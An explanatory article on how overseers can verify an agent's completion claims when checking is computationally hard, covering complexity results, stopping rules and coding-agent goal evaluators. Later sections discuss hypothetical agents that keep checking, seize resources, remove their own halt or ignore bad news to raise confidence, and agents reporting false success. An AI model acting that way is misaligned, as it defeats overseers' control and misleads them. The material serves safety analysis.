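# How to tell that an agent's goal is met when checking success is computationally hard

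## What makes a goal hard to check

In artificial intelligence, an *agent* is a system that acts over many steps to reach a goal. Most agents today are language models with access to tools such as a code editor or a web browser. Others are planners and solvers, programs that search for a sequence of actions or for values that fit a set of constraints. An agent with a finite task must eventually stop and report success. Success is easy to check for many goals, such as creating a file. For others, checking the result takes as much work as producing it, or far more, and whoever requested the result usually has less computing power and less time than the agent.

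The *overseer* is the person or program that must decide whether the agent has met its goal. The *specification* is the precise statement of that goal, and the *goal check* is the procedure that decides whether a result satisfies the specification. A *completion claim* is the agent's statement or signal that it has succeeded.

An agent can misjudge whether it has met its goal in two ways. It can stop on a wrong result and announce success, which is a *false success*. It can also reach the goal, fail to notice, and keep working. This is often harmful, because the extra steps cost money and an agent that keeps editing a correct program may break it.

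The overseer's check has errors of its own. Its *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong results it passes, and its *false rejection rate* is the share of right results it rejects. A check has *soundness* if it never accepts false claims, or does so only with a small stated probability. It has *completeness* if every true claim has some way to pass. A check that rejects everything is sound but useless, so an overseer needs both properties.

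Suppose a courier company gives a planning agent a van, a depot and 50 addresses, and asks for a round that starts and ends at the depot. Checking the agent's work can be hard for unrelated reasons. One is computation. If the company wants the shortest possible round, it may have all the data but need too many steps to work out whether the agent found one. Another is observation. A computer with a truthful delivery record can easily check whether parcel 37 reached the right person, but somebody has to get that record through a signature, a photograph or a phone call. A third is expert judgement. If the specification requires drivers to handle complaints fairly, data on distances can't show whether they did, so an experienced person has to assess it. Theorists can model that person as an *oracle*, a source of answers that one can query but not inspect.

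Faster computers make a goal easier to check only when the difficulty is the amount of computation required. Mathematicians have also proved more about this difficulty than about the others, in the field called computational complexity.

### One courier, several goals

Complexity theory classifies yes/no questions by how the computation needed to answer them grows with the size of the input. A "problem" is a family of such questions, such as "is there a round of at most so many kilometres?" asked for every possible map. Its complexity measures the computation needed for the hardest map of each size.

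If an agent's goal is "visit all 50 addresses within 200 km", the overseer can check a proposed route by ticking off the addresses and adding up 51 distances. Doubling the number of addresses roughly doubles the work. Whether a given route meets the goal is a question in *P* (polynomial time), the class of questions that some program answers in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. Theorists treat P as their rough definition of "feasible", though it also allows programs too slow to be practical, such as one that takes $n^{20}$ steps on an input of length $n$.

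Now suppose the agent claims that a route within 200 km exists but doesn't provide one. Whether such a route exists is a question in *NP* (nondeterministic polynomial time), the class of questions for which every true "yes" has evidence that a program can verify in polynomial time. Here the evidence is the route. Extra evidence produced along with a result to make the result quick to check is called a *certificate*. Theorists call the powerful, untrusted party that argues for a claim the *prover* and the weaker party that tests it the *verifier*. In the courier example, the agent is the prover and the overseer is the verifier.

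If a problem is in NP, every yes-instance has a certificate that can be checked quickly, but there may be no quick way to find it. In a 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity, *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying all groups of that size, but once somebody names the 300, a program can check them by looking up 44,850 friendships. Fortnow adds that this problem, the travelling salesman problem (finding a courier's shortest round trip) and tens of thousands of others can be reduced to each other, so a fast method for one would yield a fast method for all.

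Problems of this kind are *NP-complete*. More generally, a problem is *hard* for a class if every problem in the class translates into it in polynomial time, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class. This sense of "complete" is unrelated to the completeness of a check.

"No shorter route exists" is a claim about every possible route. There are 50 factorial orders in which to visit 50 addresses, about $3 \times 10^{64}$, and a computer that examined a billion billion of them each second would need about $10^{39}$ years. The claim belongs to *coNP*, the counterpart of NP for claims that have a short refutation when they are false. Here the refutation would be a shorter route. If the claim is true, nobody knows of a short proof that works in every case. The agent's own 187 km route shows that 187 km is possible, but not whether 186 km is. Many practical instances do have certificates of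 optimality, but the agent has to produce them separately from the route.

The claim "on time whatever the traffic does" has yet another form. The courier picks the first address, the traffic determines the delay, the courier picks the next address after seeing that delay, and so on 50 times. The claim is that there is a first move such that, for every delay, there is a second move such that, for every delay, there is a third, down to the last parcel. With only three possible delays on each leg, there are $3^{50}$ possible sequences of delays, about $7 \times 10^{23}$. Claims of this form belong to *PSPACE*, the class of questions that a program can answer with a polynomially bounded amount of memory, however long it takes. Little memory is enough because the program can work through one sequence of moves and delays at a time and reuse the space. A written-out strategy is generally too long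 to serve as a short certificate, since it may need a separate instruction for every history of delays. However, an overseer who can question the agent over many rounds can check even PSPACE claims.

P lies inside both NP and coNP, which both lie inside PSPACE. Some questions fall outside all four. A question is *undecidable* if no program can answer it correctly on every input, however much time and memory it has. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. The courier company runs into this when it asks whether proposed dispatch software will eventually produce a route for every possible list of orders.

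### Checking a plan

Automated planning, the branch of AI that computes sequences of actions, has clear results on how the form of a goal determines the difficulty of checking it. In *classical planning*, a state is a set of facts, such as "the van is at address 12" and "parcel 12 is on board". Each action has a list of facts it requires, a list it adds and a list it deletes, and the goal is a set of facts that must hold at the end. *On the Computational Complexity of Plan Verification* (Lin, Olz and colleagues, 2024) establishes how hard it is to verify classical plans and to verify that they are optimal. *On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification* (Behnke, Höller and Biundo, 2015) gives the basic result for *hierarchical planning*, which also prescribes how large tasks break down into smaller ones. *Complexity Results in Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, Jensen and Schwarzentruber) gives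 the corresponding result for *epistemic planning*, which deals with goals about who knows what.

| What the overseer must check | Complexity | Proved or reported by |
|---|---|---|
| A classical plan reaches its goal | in P | Lin and colleagues |
| No shorter plan exists than the given classical plan | coNP-complete | Lin and colleagues |
| An action sequence solves a hierarchical planning problem | NP-complete | Behnke and colleagues |
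| A plan produces the required knowledge among several parties | PSPACE-hard | Bolander and colleagues |

The first row needs only a simulation. A program starts from the initial state, tests whether each action's requirements hold, updates the facts, and compares the final state with the goal.

Whether a plan is optimal depends only on its length, as Lin and colleagues point out. A plan of 120 actions is optimal if no plan of at most 119 exists. Deciding whether a shorter plan exists is NP-complete, so confirming that none exists is coNP-complete. This assumes the agent has written the plan out. If it reports only the number 120, the check becomes PSPACE-complete, even for classical planning with every action listed concretely. Plans can be exponentially longer than the problems they solve (the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with $n$ discs takes $2^n - 1$ moves), so when only a plan's length is known,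 a shorter alternative may still be far too long to write down. If the plan itself has been written out, any shorter alternative can be too.

Lin and colleagues show that accepting a nearly optimal plan does not make checking easier in the worst case. A company rarely needs the best round, but deciding whether a plan comes within $k$ actions of the optimum has the same complexity as deciding whether it is optimal. The overseer still has to rule out every plan below some length.

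In hierarchical planning, even checking whether a sequence of actions is a solution is difficult, because the goal also restricts the method. Suppose the company's handbook breaks "serve the tower block" into fetching the key, making the deliveries and returning the key, and breaks each of these down further. A sequence of actions is a solution only if it can be carried out, reaches the goal, and comes from a permitted breakdown of the original task. The van's log does not show which action served which task, so the overseer has to reconstruct this, and the number of possible reconstructions grows very quickly when tasks can overlap in time.

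Behnke and colleagues proved the problem NP-hard by encoding another NP-complete problem in it, that of deciding whether one can choose at most $k$ points in a network so that every link touches a chosen point. They turn the network into a set of tasks and a fixed sequence of actions, so that a legitimate breakdown exists exactly when such a choice of points does. The result holds even when actions have no requirements or effects and any sequence will run, so the difficulty lies entirely in reconstructing the breakdown. Lin and colleagues strengthened the result by showing that the check stays NP-complete even when there is nothing left to break down and the overseer only has to decide whether a sequence respects a partial ordering of given tasks. If the same action appears many times in the log, matching its occurrences to the tasks is already hard.

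Since the problem is in NP, the agent can spare the overseer this work by handing over a full record of its choices, including which action fulfils which task. It already knows these choices if it planned from the handbook. But the problem gets harder if the handbook uses templates with variables ("serve building X with key Y") instead of concrete tasks. Checking a sequence against templates is PSPACE-hard, because even a short sequence can result from an enormously long chain of task breakdowns.

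Bolander and colleagues illustrate the epistemic case with an example in which two people should both learn a fact without either knowing that the other has learned it. The plan is to tell one privately, then the other. To check it, an overseer must track what is true and what each person considers possible, including what the other believes. In the formal model, a state is a collection of possible worlds, an action is a collection of possible events, and executing the action pairs every world with every event that could have happened in it. A private message has at least two possible events, "the message arrived" and "nothing happened", so the number of worlds can double with each action. After 50 actions, the state may be too large to write down, although the plan fits on a page. Bolander and colleagues use this growth to construct a short plan that builds a tree of all true/false assignments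 to a formula's variables. Checking the plan's goal then amounts to solving a standard PSPACE-complete problem about such formulas.

Plans that branch are also hard to verify. Behnke and colleagues cite results by Lang and Zanuttini on plans with instructions such as "if the recipient is out, try the neighbour", where the agent chooses a branch based on what it knows at that moment. Verifying such a plan when it has no loops is complete for the class of problems of the form "for every $x$ there is a $y$", one level above NP and coNP. If the plan has loops, verification can require exponential memory.

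### Tasks in an environment that responds

In classical planning, each action is assumed to do what its description says. Around 2000, Michael Wooldridge and Paul Dunne began to study agents whose environment can respond to the same action in several ways. *On the Computational Complexity of Designing Bounded Agents* (Laurence, Dunne and Wooldridge, 2003) defines an environment as a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a rule that gives the possible next states for every history and new action. An agent is a function from histories to actions. In an *achievement task*, such as the courier's "deliver every parcel", the agent must ensure that every possible run passes through at least one of a set of good states. In a *maintenance task*, such as "never let the vaccines get warm", it must ensure that no run enters any of a set of bad states. In the basic version, the number of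 actions in a run is limited.

Determining whether any agent is guaranteed to succeed takes little computation if the environment's response depends only on its current state. One marks the goal states, then repeatedly marks every state with an action whose possible outcomes are all marked already, until no more states can be marked. If the response can depend on the whole history, this method no longer works, because each history must be treated as a separate state. The problem is then NP-complete when each action has a single outcome and PSPACE-complete when an action may have several. It is equally hard for achievement and maintenance goals.

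Stewart's *The complexity of achievement and maintenance problems in agent-based systems* describes the PSPACE-complete case as a game in which the environment makes the agent's task as difficult as possible, as traffic might for a courier. Stewart corrected a flaw in the original definition of a time-limited environment and proved the result again from first principles. His construction needs only three environment states and two actions. An overseer therefore cannot judge the difficulty by the size of the environment, because the difficulty comes from the rule that turns histories into outcomes.

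These results are about whether a successful agent exists, but an overseer usually has to check a particular agent. Laurence and colleagues study *reactive* agents, which choose each action from the current state alone and so can be written down as a table with an entry per state. Deciding whether a successful reactive agent exists is complete for $\Sigma_2^p$, the class of claims of the form "there is an $x$ such that for every $y$", where $x$ is the table and $y$ is a run. Once the overseer has an agent's table, the remaining question is whether every run succeeds. That is a coNP question, like whether a route is the shortest. One failed run refutes the claim that the agent meets its goal, but successful runs prove it only if they cover every case.

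Whether a goal has a time limit strongly affects how hard it is to check. An observer can confirm a delivery when it happens, but no finite period of watching can confirm that vaccines never get warm. Stewart notes that requiring an agent to maintain a condition indefinitely leads to undecidable problems. If the time limit is exponentially longer than in the achievement version, the problem is decidable but can require exponential memory. A specification with an end date is therefore much easier to check than one with "always", even if the two look alike to the person writing them.

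### Goals about what a program does

Much of what agents now produce is software, and the goal is usually for it to be correct on every input. A theorem published by Henry Gordon Rice in 1953 rules out a general check for such goals. It covers any property that some programs have and others don't, and that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. Every such property is undecidable, which means no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether the program has it.

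Suppose the courier company had a checker that could tell, for any dispatch program, whether it returns a correct route for every list of orders. Take an arbitrary program $M$ and an input $x$, and write a new dispatch program that first runs $M$ on $x$, discards the result, and then finds a correct route by trying all of them. The new program is correct on every list if $M$ halts on $x$, and never returns anything if $M$ runs forever. The checker could therefore be used to decide whether $M$ halts on $x$. No program can decide that in general, so no such checker can exist.

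The theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, but there may still be a proof that this particular program is correct. An agent that wrote the program with a proof in mind may be able to supply one.

Rice's theorem also doesn't directly cover how a program works, such as how fast it runs, since two programs can compute the same outputs at very different speeds. Stewart uses it to argue that no algorithm can decide whether a given program runs in polynomial time. The conclusion is correct, but strictly it needs a separate argument. His definitions require environments whose rules run in polynomial time, and because he can't test an arbitrary rule for this, he attaches a clock to each one. The rule comes with a number $k$, and the clock halts any computation on an input of length $n$ that goes beyond $n^k + k$ steps. A halted computation counts as a rejection. Every clocked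 rule runs in polynomial time, and every polynomial-time rule has a clocked version, so the restriction excludes none of the rules he wants. Similarly, an overseer can often require results in a form that guarantees a property, which is easier than accepting any result and then testing for it.

### How much a hardness result proves

Undecidability holds unconditionally, but the hardness of NP-complete and coNP-complete checks depends on P differing from NP, which is still unproven. If P equaled NP, coNP would also equal P, and some polynomial-time program would check that a route is the shortest. The hardness of PSPACE-complete checks depends only on the weaker assumption that P differs from PSPACE.

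Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, but recent results have made confident claims in this area look risky. In October 2026, *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, with a proof found by an internal Claude model and formalized in the proof language Lean. 3-SAT is the NP-complete problem of choosing true or false for $n$ variables so that every condition in a list of three-part conditions holds. The hypothesis said that any method for solving it needs time exponential in $n$ in the worst case, and researchers had long used it to argue that other problems must be slow too. OpenAI also refuted it. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) recounts that this news lowered his confidence that P differs from NP from 97% to 95%, and that he raised it to 96% in November, when both companies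 proved an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP.

Experts disagree about how long the P versus NP question will stay open. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) quotes Aaronson as feeling for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP is not far off. A week later, Fortnow did not expect to see one in his lifetime, from people or machines.

Whether a hardness assumption is true may matter less than one would expect to an overseer with a practical goal to check. OpenAI's new algorithm refutes a famous one, the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), but doesn't make any real goal check faster. Stefan Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the faster of the algorithm's two versions still searches exhaustively on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which includes every input that fits in any computer's memory. Fortnow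 makes the corresponding point about P and NP, which could turn out to be equal through an algorithm too slow to use, or different while solvers continue to work well on the problems people care about.

The second possibility already occurs in practice. The $10^{39}$-year estimate assumed that an overseer checks routes one by one, but exact solvers discard whole families of routes at once and routinely solve tours of 50 addresses. A complexity class such as coNP describes how worst-case difficulty grows with input size, so we can't use it to infer how hard the problem is for a particular town.

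Stewart grants that solvers can handle quite sizeable practical instances of NP-complete problems, but he considers PSPACE-complete problems out of reach of such methods. That seems too pessimistic. Finding a classical plan is PSPACE-complete, and Bolander and colleagues mention the Fast-Forward planner as an influential system for that task. It guides its search using a simplified version of the problem in which actions never delete facts. PSPACE-completeness is a reason to expect that some inputs will be hard, but it doesn't help much in predicting which ones.

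The person who writes the specification can often make the goal easier to check. If every rule in the courier's handbook puts its sub-tasks in a fixed order, checking a hierarchical plan becomes the same problem as parsing a sentence with a context-free grammar, the kind of grammar that defines most programming languages. That takes polynomial time, and Lin and colleagues list several verifiers built on ordinary parsers. Goals about knowledge can also be made easier to check. If the company announces each delivery to everyone at once instead of sending private messages, the number of possible worlds never grows from one step to the next, so the overseer can check the plan by simulating it.

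## When an agent should stop checking

An agent that is unsure whether it has met its goal can usually gain some confidence by running another test, rereading its work or searching longer for a better route, but these all take time and money. *Resource-bounded and Time-critical Reasoning* (Greenwald and Zilberstein, 2003) explains that the statistician Irving Good used the term "type II rationality" for decision-making that takes into account the resources that thinking uses. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald later applied the idea to computer programs, treating each computation as an action that uses resources and has an expected benefit. According to a chapter of their book *Do the Right Thing*, summarized in *Rational Metareasoning* (Liu, 1999), computing isn't worthwhile when the time it takes outweighs the likely gain or when its outcome can't make a difference.

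An agent should check again only if the expected loss the check avoids outweighs the resources it uses. A check that can't change what the agent does next avoids no loss.

### What another check is worth

Suppose an agent's result is wrong with probability 0.2. Each check catches 90% of wrong results and never rejects right ones, and catching an error saves 100 units of money. The first check finds an error with probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, so it saves 18 units on average.

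Of every 100 such results, 80 are right and pass, 18 are wrong and fail, and 2 are wrong and pass. If the agent's result passes, the chance that it is wrong is 2 in 82, or about 2.4%. A second check is worth 2.4% of 90 units, or about 2.2 units. If the result passes again, the chance that it is wrong falls to about 0.25%, and a third check is worth about 0.2 units. Each check uses 1 unit, so the agent should check twice and then stop.

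Let $p$ be the current probability that the result is wrong, $d$ the share of wrong results a check catches, $L$ the benefit of catching one, and $c$ the resources the check uses, measured in the same units as $L$. Another check is worth running if $pdL > c$. Each time the result passes a check, $p$ falls to $p(1-d)/(1-pd)$.

This calculation fails if the checks tend to miss the same errors, because it assumes that a second check has a 90% chance of catching an error that the first one missed. If the agent reruns the same test suite, the 2 wrong results that passed the first time will pass again. The second check is then worth nothing and the doubt stays at 2.4%, but an agent that assumes independent checks will put it at 0.25%, about ten times too low. If half of the missed errors are undetectable by any check of this kind, the second check is worth about 1.2 units and the third about 0.06,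 and no number of repetitions brings the doubt below 1.2%. A weaker check that works differently can be more useful. If it catches only half of the errors that the test suite missed, it is still worth 1.2 units when a rerun is worth zero.

An agent may also be able to report "unknown" instead of claiming that its goal is met. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) calculates the value of a check for an agent that can act on a premise, verify it first, or abstain. The check has value only if the agent would act after one outcome and abstain after the other.

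In the worked example, suppose delivering a wrong result means a loss of 100 units and answering "unknown" means a loss of 10. Without a check, delivering the result has an expected loss of 20, so the agent should answer "unknown". If the result passes the check, the expected loss from delivering it falls to 2.4, so the agent should deliver it. The result passes 82% of the time, so the check reduces the expected loss by 0.82 × (10 − 2.4), or about 6.2 units.

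If a wrong result carries a loss of 1,000 units, a single check becomes worthless. Delivering the result after a pass would still have an expected loss of 24 units, so the agent would answer "unknown" whether the check passed or failed. But two independent passes would reduce that expected loss to 2.5, and a plan to check up to twice saves about 4 units even after counting the loss from the checks themselves. An agent that considers only the next check would miss this saving.

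The overseer also has to set a sensible penalty for answering "unknown". If abstaining is the agent's best choice without a check, even a perfect check is worth at most the penalty for abstaining times the probability that the result is right. In the example, with a penalty of 1 unit for "unknown", that is 0.8 units, so the agent should abstain immediately rather than run a check that adds 1 unit, however large the penalty for a wrong result. If "unknown" carries no penalty, an agent that minimizes its expected penalty has no reason to risk a wrong answer.

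### When to stop improving a result

Many agents improve their result while they work. An *anytime algorithm* gradually improves a solution and returns the current one if someone interrupts it. Route-finding programs often work this way. In 2018, Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein, in *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction*, compared rules for interrupting them. They describe the utility of a solution of quality $q$ at time $t$ as

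$$U(q,t) = U_I(q) - U_C(t),$$

where $U_I$ is the value of the solution and $U_C$ is the cost of the time spent. The program should stop when further computation no longer has a positive expected value. Calculating this exactly means considering every later decision to continue or stop, which is often intractable, so practical systems estimate it.

*Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms* (Hansen and Zilberstein, 2001) uses dynamic programming to decide when to stop, given that progress is uncertain and monitoring uses resources. The method relies on a performance profile, a statistical model of how solution quality changes over time. According to Svegliato and colleagues, building a profile often requires solving more than a thousand instances in advance. They instead fit a curve to the progress of the current run and extrapolate it.

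Both methods, the fitted curve and performance profiles, were tested on a standard program for finding short round trips, with 50 instances at each size from 50 to 90 cities. How far ahead the stopping rule looked mattered most. With the fitted curve, a rule that considered only the next step lost between 14% and 37% of the utility, depending on the number of cities, while a rule that considered the best point on the projected curve lost between 1.1% and 1.6%. With performance profiles, the same two rules lost 34% to 57% and 1.8% to 3.7%. Searches often stall before they improve again, and a program that looks only one step ahead will stop during the stall.

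An agent can decide whether to stop by looking only one check ahead if each check adds less value than the one before, as in the worked example without the "unknown" option. In that example, if the next check isn't worth running, no later one is either.

A stopping rule also depends on the penalty someone has assigned to time. Svegliato and colleagues ran theirs on a small robot that kept refining a path to reduce the chance of hitting boxes. The robot avoided the boxes entirely when the penalty was low, but stopped planning early and took a dangerous path between them when it was high.

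Working out the best times to check can itself take too much computation. *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions* examines when an agent carrying out a plan should verify that the conditions for its next actions still hold. Plans with only three steps were already hard for the exact solvers of the time, so the paper proposes heuristics.

A similar decision arises when a language model reasons at length before acting. *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents* (2026) trains a small component to decide at regular checkpoints whether the model has reasoned enough. The component is trained to treat an action as good if the model would choose it after reasoning in full. Waiting for another checkpoint multiplies the reward by a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.98, waiting five more checkpoints is worthwhile only if it raises the probability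 of a good action from 80% to at least 88.5%. The component learns whether further reasoning would change the action, which is Russell and Wefald's second case. It doesn't learn whether the action is right, so if full reasoning would lead to a false success, the component is trained to stop early with the same false success.

### The optimality gap

For some goals, an agent can prove a limit on how much further search could improve its result. Suppose it has a route of 104 km and a proof that no route is shorter than 100 km. Its route is then at most 4% longer than the shortest possible route. This difference between the best known result and the proved limit is the *optimality gap*. If the courier company accepts routes within 5% of the best, the agent can stop.

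An agent can also use the gap without a fixed tolerance. Further search can save at most 4 km, so if saving 4 km of driving is worth less than another hour of computing, the agent should stop, and it can decide this without forecasting its own progress. But a large gap doesn't mean that further search will find a shorter route. The 104 km route may already be the shortest, in which case the remaining work would only raise the lower bound to 104 km.

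Svegliato and colleagues used the length of the shortest network connecting all the cities as a lower bound, which is quick to compute. No round trip can be shorter, because removing one leg from a round trip leaves a network that still connects all the cities. Even the best round trip is longer than this bound, so the gap between a trip's length and the bound never closes. Tighter bounds narrow the gap but take more work to prove.

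An agent may also be unable to reach the tolerance. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in its section *Defining a Solution*, notes that guaranteed near-optimality is much easier to achieve than optimality for some tasks and just as hard for others. Lin and colleagues proved that plan length is one of the hard cases. An agent that stops at a set gap therefore also needs a time limit. When time runs out, it can report both numbers, 104 and 100, which is more useful to the overseer than "unknown".

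### Fixed budgets and confidence thresholds

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed budget, such as three checks or one hour. Svegliato and colleagues note that it works well when both the program's progress and the urgency of the answer are predictable. An overseer can also enforce a budget without relying on the agent's estimate of its own success. A confidence threshold adapts better to the individual case but relies on such an estimate. In the textbook's example, a robot must be 80% sure it has picked up three items of trash.

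Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, tested both kinds of rule on language-model agents that repeatedly check and revise an answer, when both the checks and the revisions can go wrong. Let $b$ be the probability that the current answer is right, $\alpha$ the probability that a revision fixes a wrong answer, and $\beta$ the probability that it spoils a right one. Another revision changes the probability of a right answer by

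$$(1-b)\alpha - b\beta,$$

which is positive only if $b$ is below $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. This break-even point was 0.954 in their most favourable setting and 0.289 in a setting where they deliberately gave the model a mismatched prompt. An agent that is 70% confident should therefore revise in the first setting and stop in the second, so no single threshold suits both.

The table gives the share of correct final answers on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The calibrated rule estimates the error rates from earlier data and stops at the break-even point. The cautious rule replaces an answer only if the new one gets at least five more votes than the old one, out of the eight that the checking model casts on each answer.

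| Model and setting | No revision | Five revisions | Calibrated rule | Cautious rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, favourable | 74.0% | 87.5% | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, mismatched prompt | 70.0% | 11.6% | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, mismatched prompt | 80.3% | 5.7% | 22.3% | 79.3% |

Revising five times gave the best result in the favourable setting but very poor results in the other two. With the mismatched prompt, a rule that made Qwen revise until at least 85% of the votes accepted the answer also made results worse, ending at 56.2%. The calibrated rule beat no revision there only by an amount within the margin of error, so most of its benefit came from leaving answers alone. With Llama, the checking model accepted right answers only about 3 percentage points more often than wrong ones. This difference was too small to estimate the error rates, and the calibrated rule failed.

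The models are small, and the mismatched prompts are artificial. The votes may also be wrong for the same reasons, a possibility that Wu and colleagues acknowledge their model leaves out. Still, the results show that a budget for checks and a budget for revisions carry different risks. Too many checks waste money, while too many revisions can destroy a correct result. Keeping the earlier version unless there is strong evidence for replacing it removes most of that risk, but it gives up some improvement when revisions work well.

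### Why a maximizer might never stop

All these rules assume that the agent loses something by checking. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers an agent that loses nothing. Someone asks it to make a fixed number of paperclips. It makes them, counts them, and is almost sure that it has succeeded. But it could have miscounted, or its memory could be faulty, so another count slightly raises the expected value of its score, while stopping does not. So the agent keeps counting, then acquires more resources so that it can count better. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, lists as an open research question how to ask for ten paperclips without this happening.

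Soares (2017) makes the same argument in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, using the enchanted broom from Disney's *Fantasia*, whose task is to fill a cauldron. If the broom is 99.9% sure the cauldron is full and has resources to spare, it will use them to raise that probability. It fetches more water in case the cauldron leaks or "full" means slightly above the brim. Soares stresses that the goal itself is modest, since the broom gets no extra points for extra buckets. The task becomes open-ended because the broom maximizes the probability of success.

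In the worked example, if the checks are independent, a tenth one is still worth about 0.00000002 units. An agent with no better use for its time should run it if it uses no other resources, and then consider an eleventh.

The argument assumes that the agent chooses whatever action gives the highest expected score, and that the score depends only on success, with no penalty for time, resources or side effects. It also assumes that some action can always raise the probability of success. Repeating a check eventually stops helping if the repetitions share blind spots, but a capable agent could build a different check. Bostrom and Soares worry about the resources it might gather to do so.

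Changing the shape of the score does little to stop an agent from checking. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that an agent will still try to maximize a score that rises ever more slowly, and suggests one that falls once the agent has achieved enough. This would discourage the broom from overfilling the cauldron but not from checking, because a broom that loses points for too much water as well as too little has more reason to measure carefully.

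### Ways to make it stop

A designer could add a probability threshold, so that the agent halts once it is 99.9% sure of success. This doesn't lead to an infinite regress, in which the agent must also be sure that it is 99.9% sure, and so on, because the program only has to compare its estimate with 0.999 and halt.

A more serious problem arises if the agent can foresee the halt and change its own program. If its goal is still to maximize the probability of success, it has a reason to remove the halt, because halting would keep it from raising that probability further. Rewarding the agent for being 99.9% sure would put the threshold into the goal, but the agent could then raise its confidence by ignoring bad news. The threshold also doesn't limit what the agent does before it reaches 99.9%. This reply works for an agent that doesn't plan around its own stopping rule, or whose goal gives it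 no reason to.

An agent can remain a maximizer and still stop checking if each further check carries a penalty. With a penalty of 1 unit per independent check, the agent in the worked example stops after two. Even if catching an error saved a trillion units instead of 100, it would stop after twelve, because each check cuts the remaining doubt by about a factor of ten. The penalty has to cover everything the agent uses, including the work of any programs it starts, or the agent will shift its checking to whatever isn't penalized. It also has to reflect harm to other people, since a check that uses few resources can still be dangerous. Bostrom accepts that the argument applies only if continuing has no relevant downside for the agent. The disagreement is therefore about whether designers can set the penalties correctly for a very capable agent.

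A deadline can also remove the reason to check. If the courier's goal is to deliver every parcel by 6 p.m., nothing it does at 7 p.m. can change whether it succeeded, so an agent that cares only about success has no reason to check again. An agent whose score depends on its own confidence would still have a reason to.

*Satisficing* is the economist Herbert Simon's term for searching until an option meets an aspiration level, a standard of what is good enough. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) gives a version for agents that learn by trial and error. The agent tries actions at random until one action's average reward exceeds the aspiration level, then keeps choosing that action. With an aspiration level of 99%, the agent in the worked example would stop after two passed checks.

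Satisficing does stop when it is used as a search procedure. But many discussions of AI safety treat it as a goal, so that any plan above a set level is acceptable, including checking endlessly or building another agent that maximizes. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) raises the objection about building a maximizer in a summary of Jessica Taylor's work. To guarantee that such an agent stops, the designer has to add a preference for doing less.

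*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) describes agents that aim for an expected score within a range. Satisficing is the special case in which the range extends up to the maximum. A range that ends below the maximum removes the incentive to pursue the last fraction of a percent. But if ordinary careful work already exceeds the upper limit, the agent would have to do worse on purpose.

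Taylor's own proposal is the *quantilizer*. It starts from a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top share of that distribution, for example the top 10%. No action can then become more than ten times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so the expected harm is at most ten times that of following the base distribution, or 100 times for the top 1%. If one person in a million would respond to a full cauldron by seizing resources to check it, a top-10% quantilizer would do so with probability at most 1 in 100,000.

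MIRI notes that this depends heavily on the base distribution, and that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One reason is that each top-10% choice can make an action up to ten times as likely as in the base distribution, and these factors multiply. If an agent chooses this way at each of ten steps, a particular sequence of actions can become up to ten billion times as likely. An agent typically decides repeatedly whether to keep checking, so to avoid this it would need to choose its whole plan at once, including when to stop.

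*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives another reason for caution about satisficing and quantilizing. It proves that, under a broad class of decision rules, agents with most possible reward functions tend to choose options that keep more outcomes available. In Pac-Man, for instance, they tend to stay alive. The class includes forms of satisficing and quantilizing, so giving up maximization doesn't by itself remove the tendency to gather resources. However, because the result is about most reward functions, it doesn't determine what an agent with a particular goal will do. A designer who includes a penalty on resources, or chooses a base distribution in which seizing them is rare, may still get an agent that stops.

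## How today's agents decide that they are done

Commercial agents usually decide that they are done without calculating the value of another check. In the simplest design, the language model that does the work also decides when to end it, and its judgement is the only goal check unless the user steps in. *Prompting*, part of OpenAI's documentation for its coding agent Codex, describes this kind of loop. The program calls the model, carries out the actions in the model's output, such as editing a file or running a command, and repeats these steps until the task is complete or the user cancels it.

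Codex and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, now both have a `/goal` command that keeps the agent working until a condition holds. The two versions differ in which model decides whether it holds.

### A second model reads the conversation

In Claude Code, the user types `/goal` and a condition of up to 4,000 characters, such as "all tests in test/auth pass". The condition also serves as the agent's first instruction. The agent then works until the point where it would normally return control to the user, which ends one *turn*. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code now sends the condition and the conversation so far to a second, smaller model. This evaluator returns one of three verdicts, with a short reason:

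- "Not yet met" starts another turn, and the agent receives the reason as guidance.
- "Met" clears the goal and records it as achieved.
- "Impossible" clears the goal and records it as failed.

The evaluator can't run commands or open files, so it judges only what the agent has brought into the conversation. It can read the test output if the agent ran the tests, and it may notice that the output is missing if the agent only claimed that they pass. If the agent edited a file after the last test run, the evaluator has to work out from the order of events that the result is out of date.

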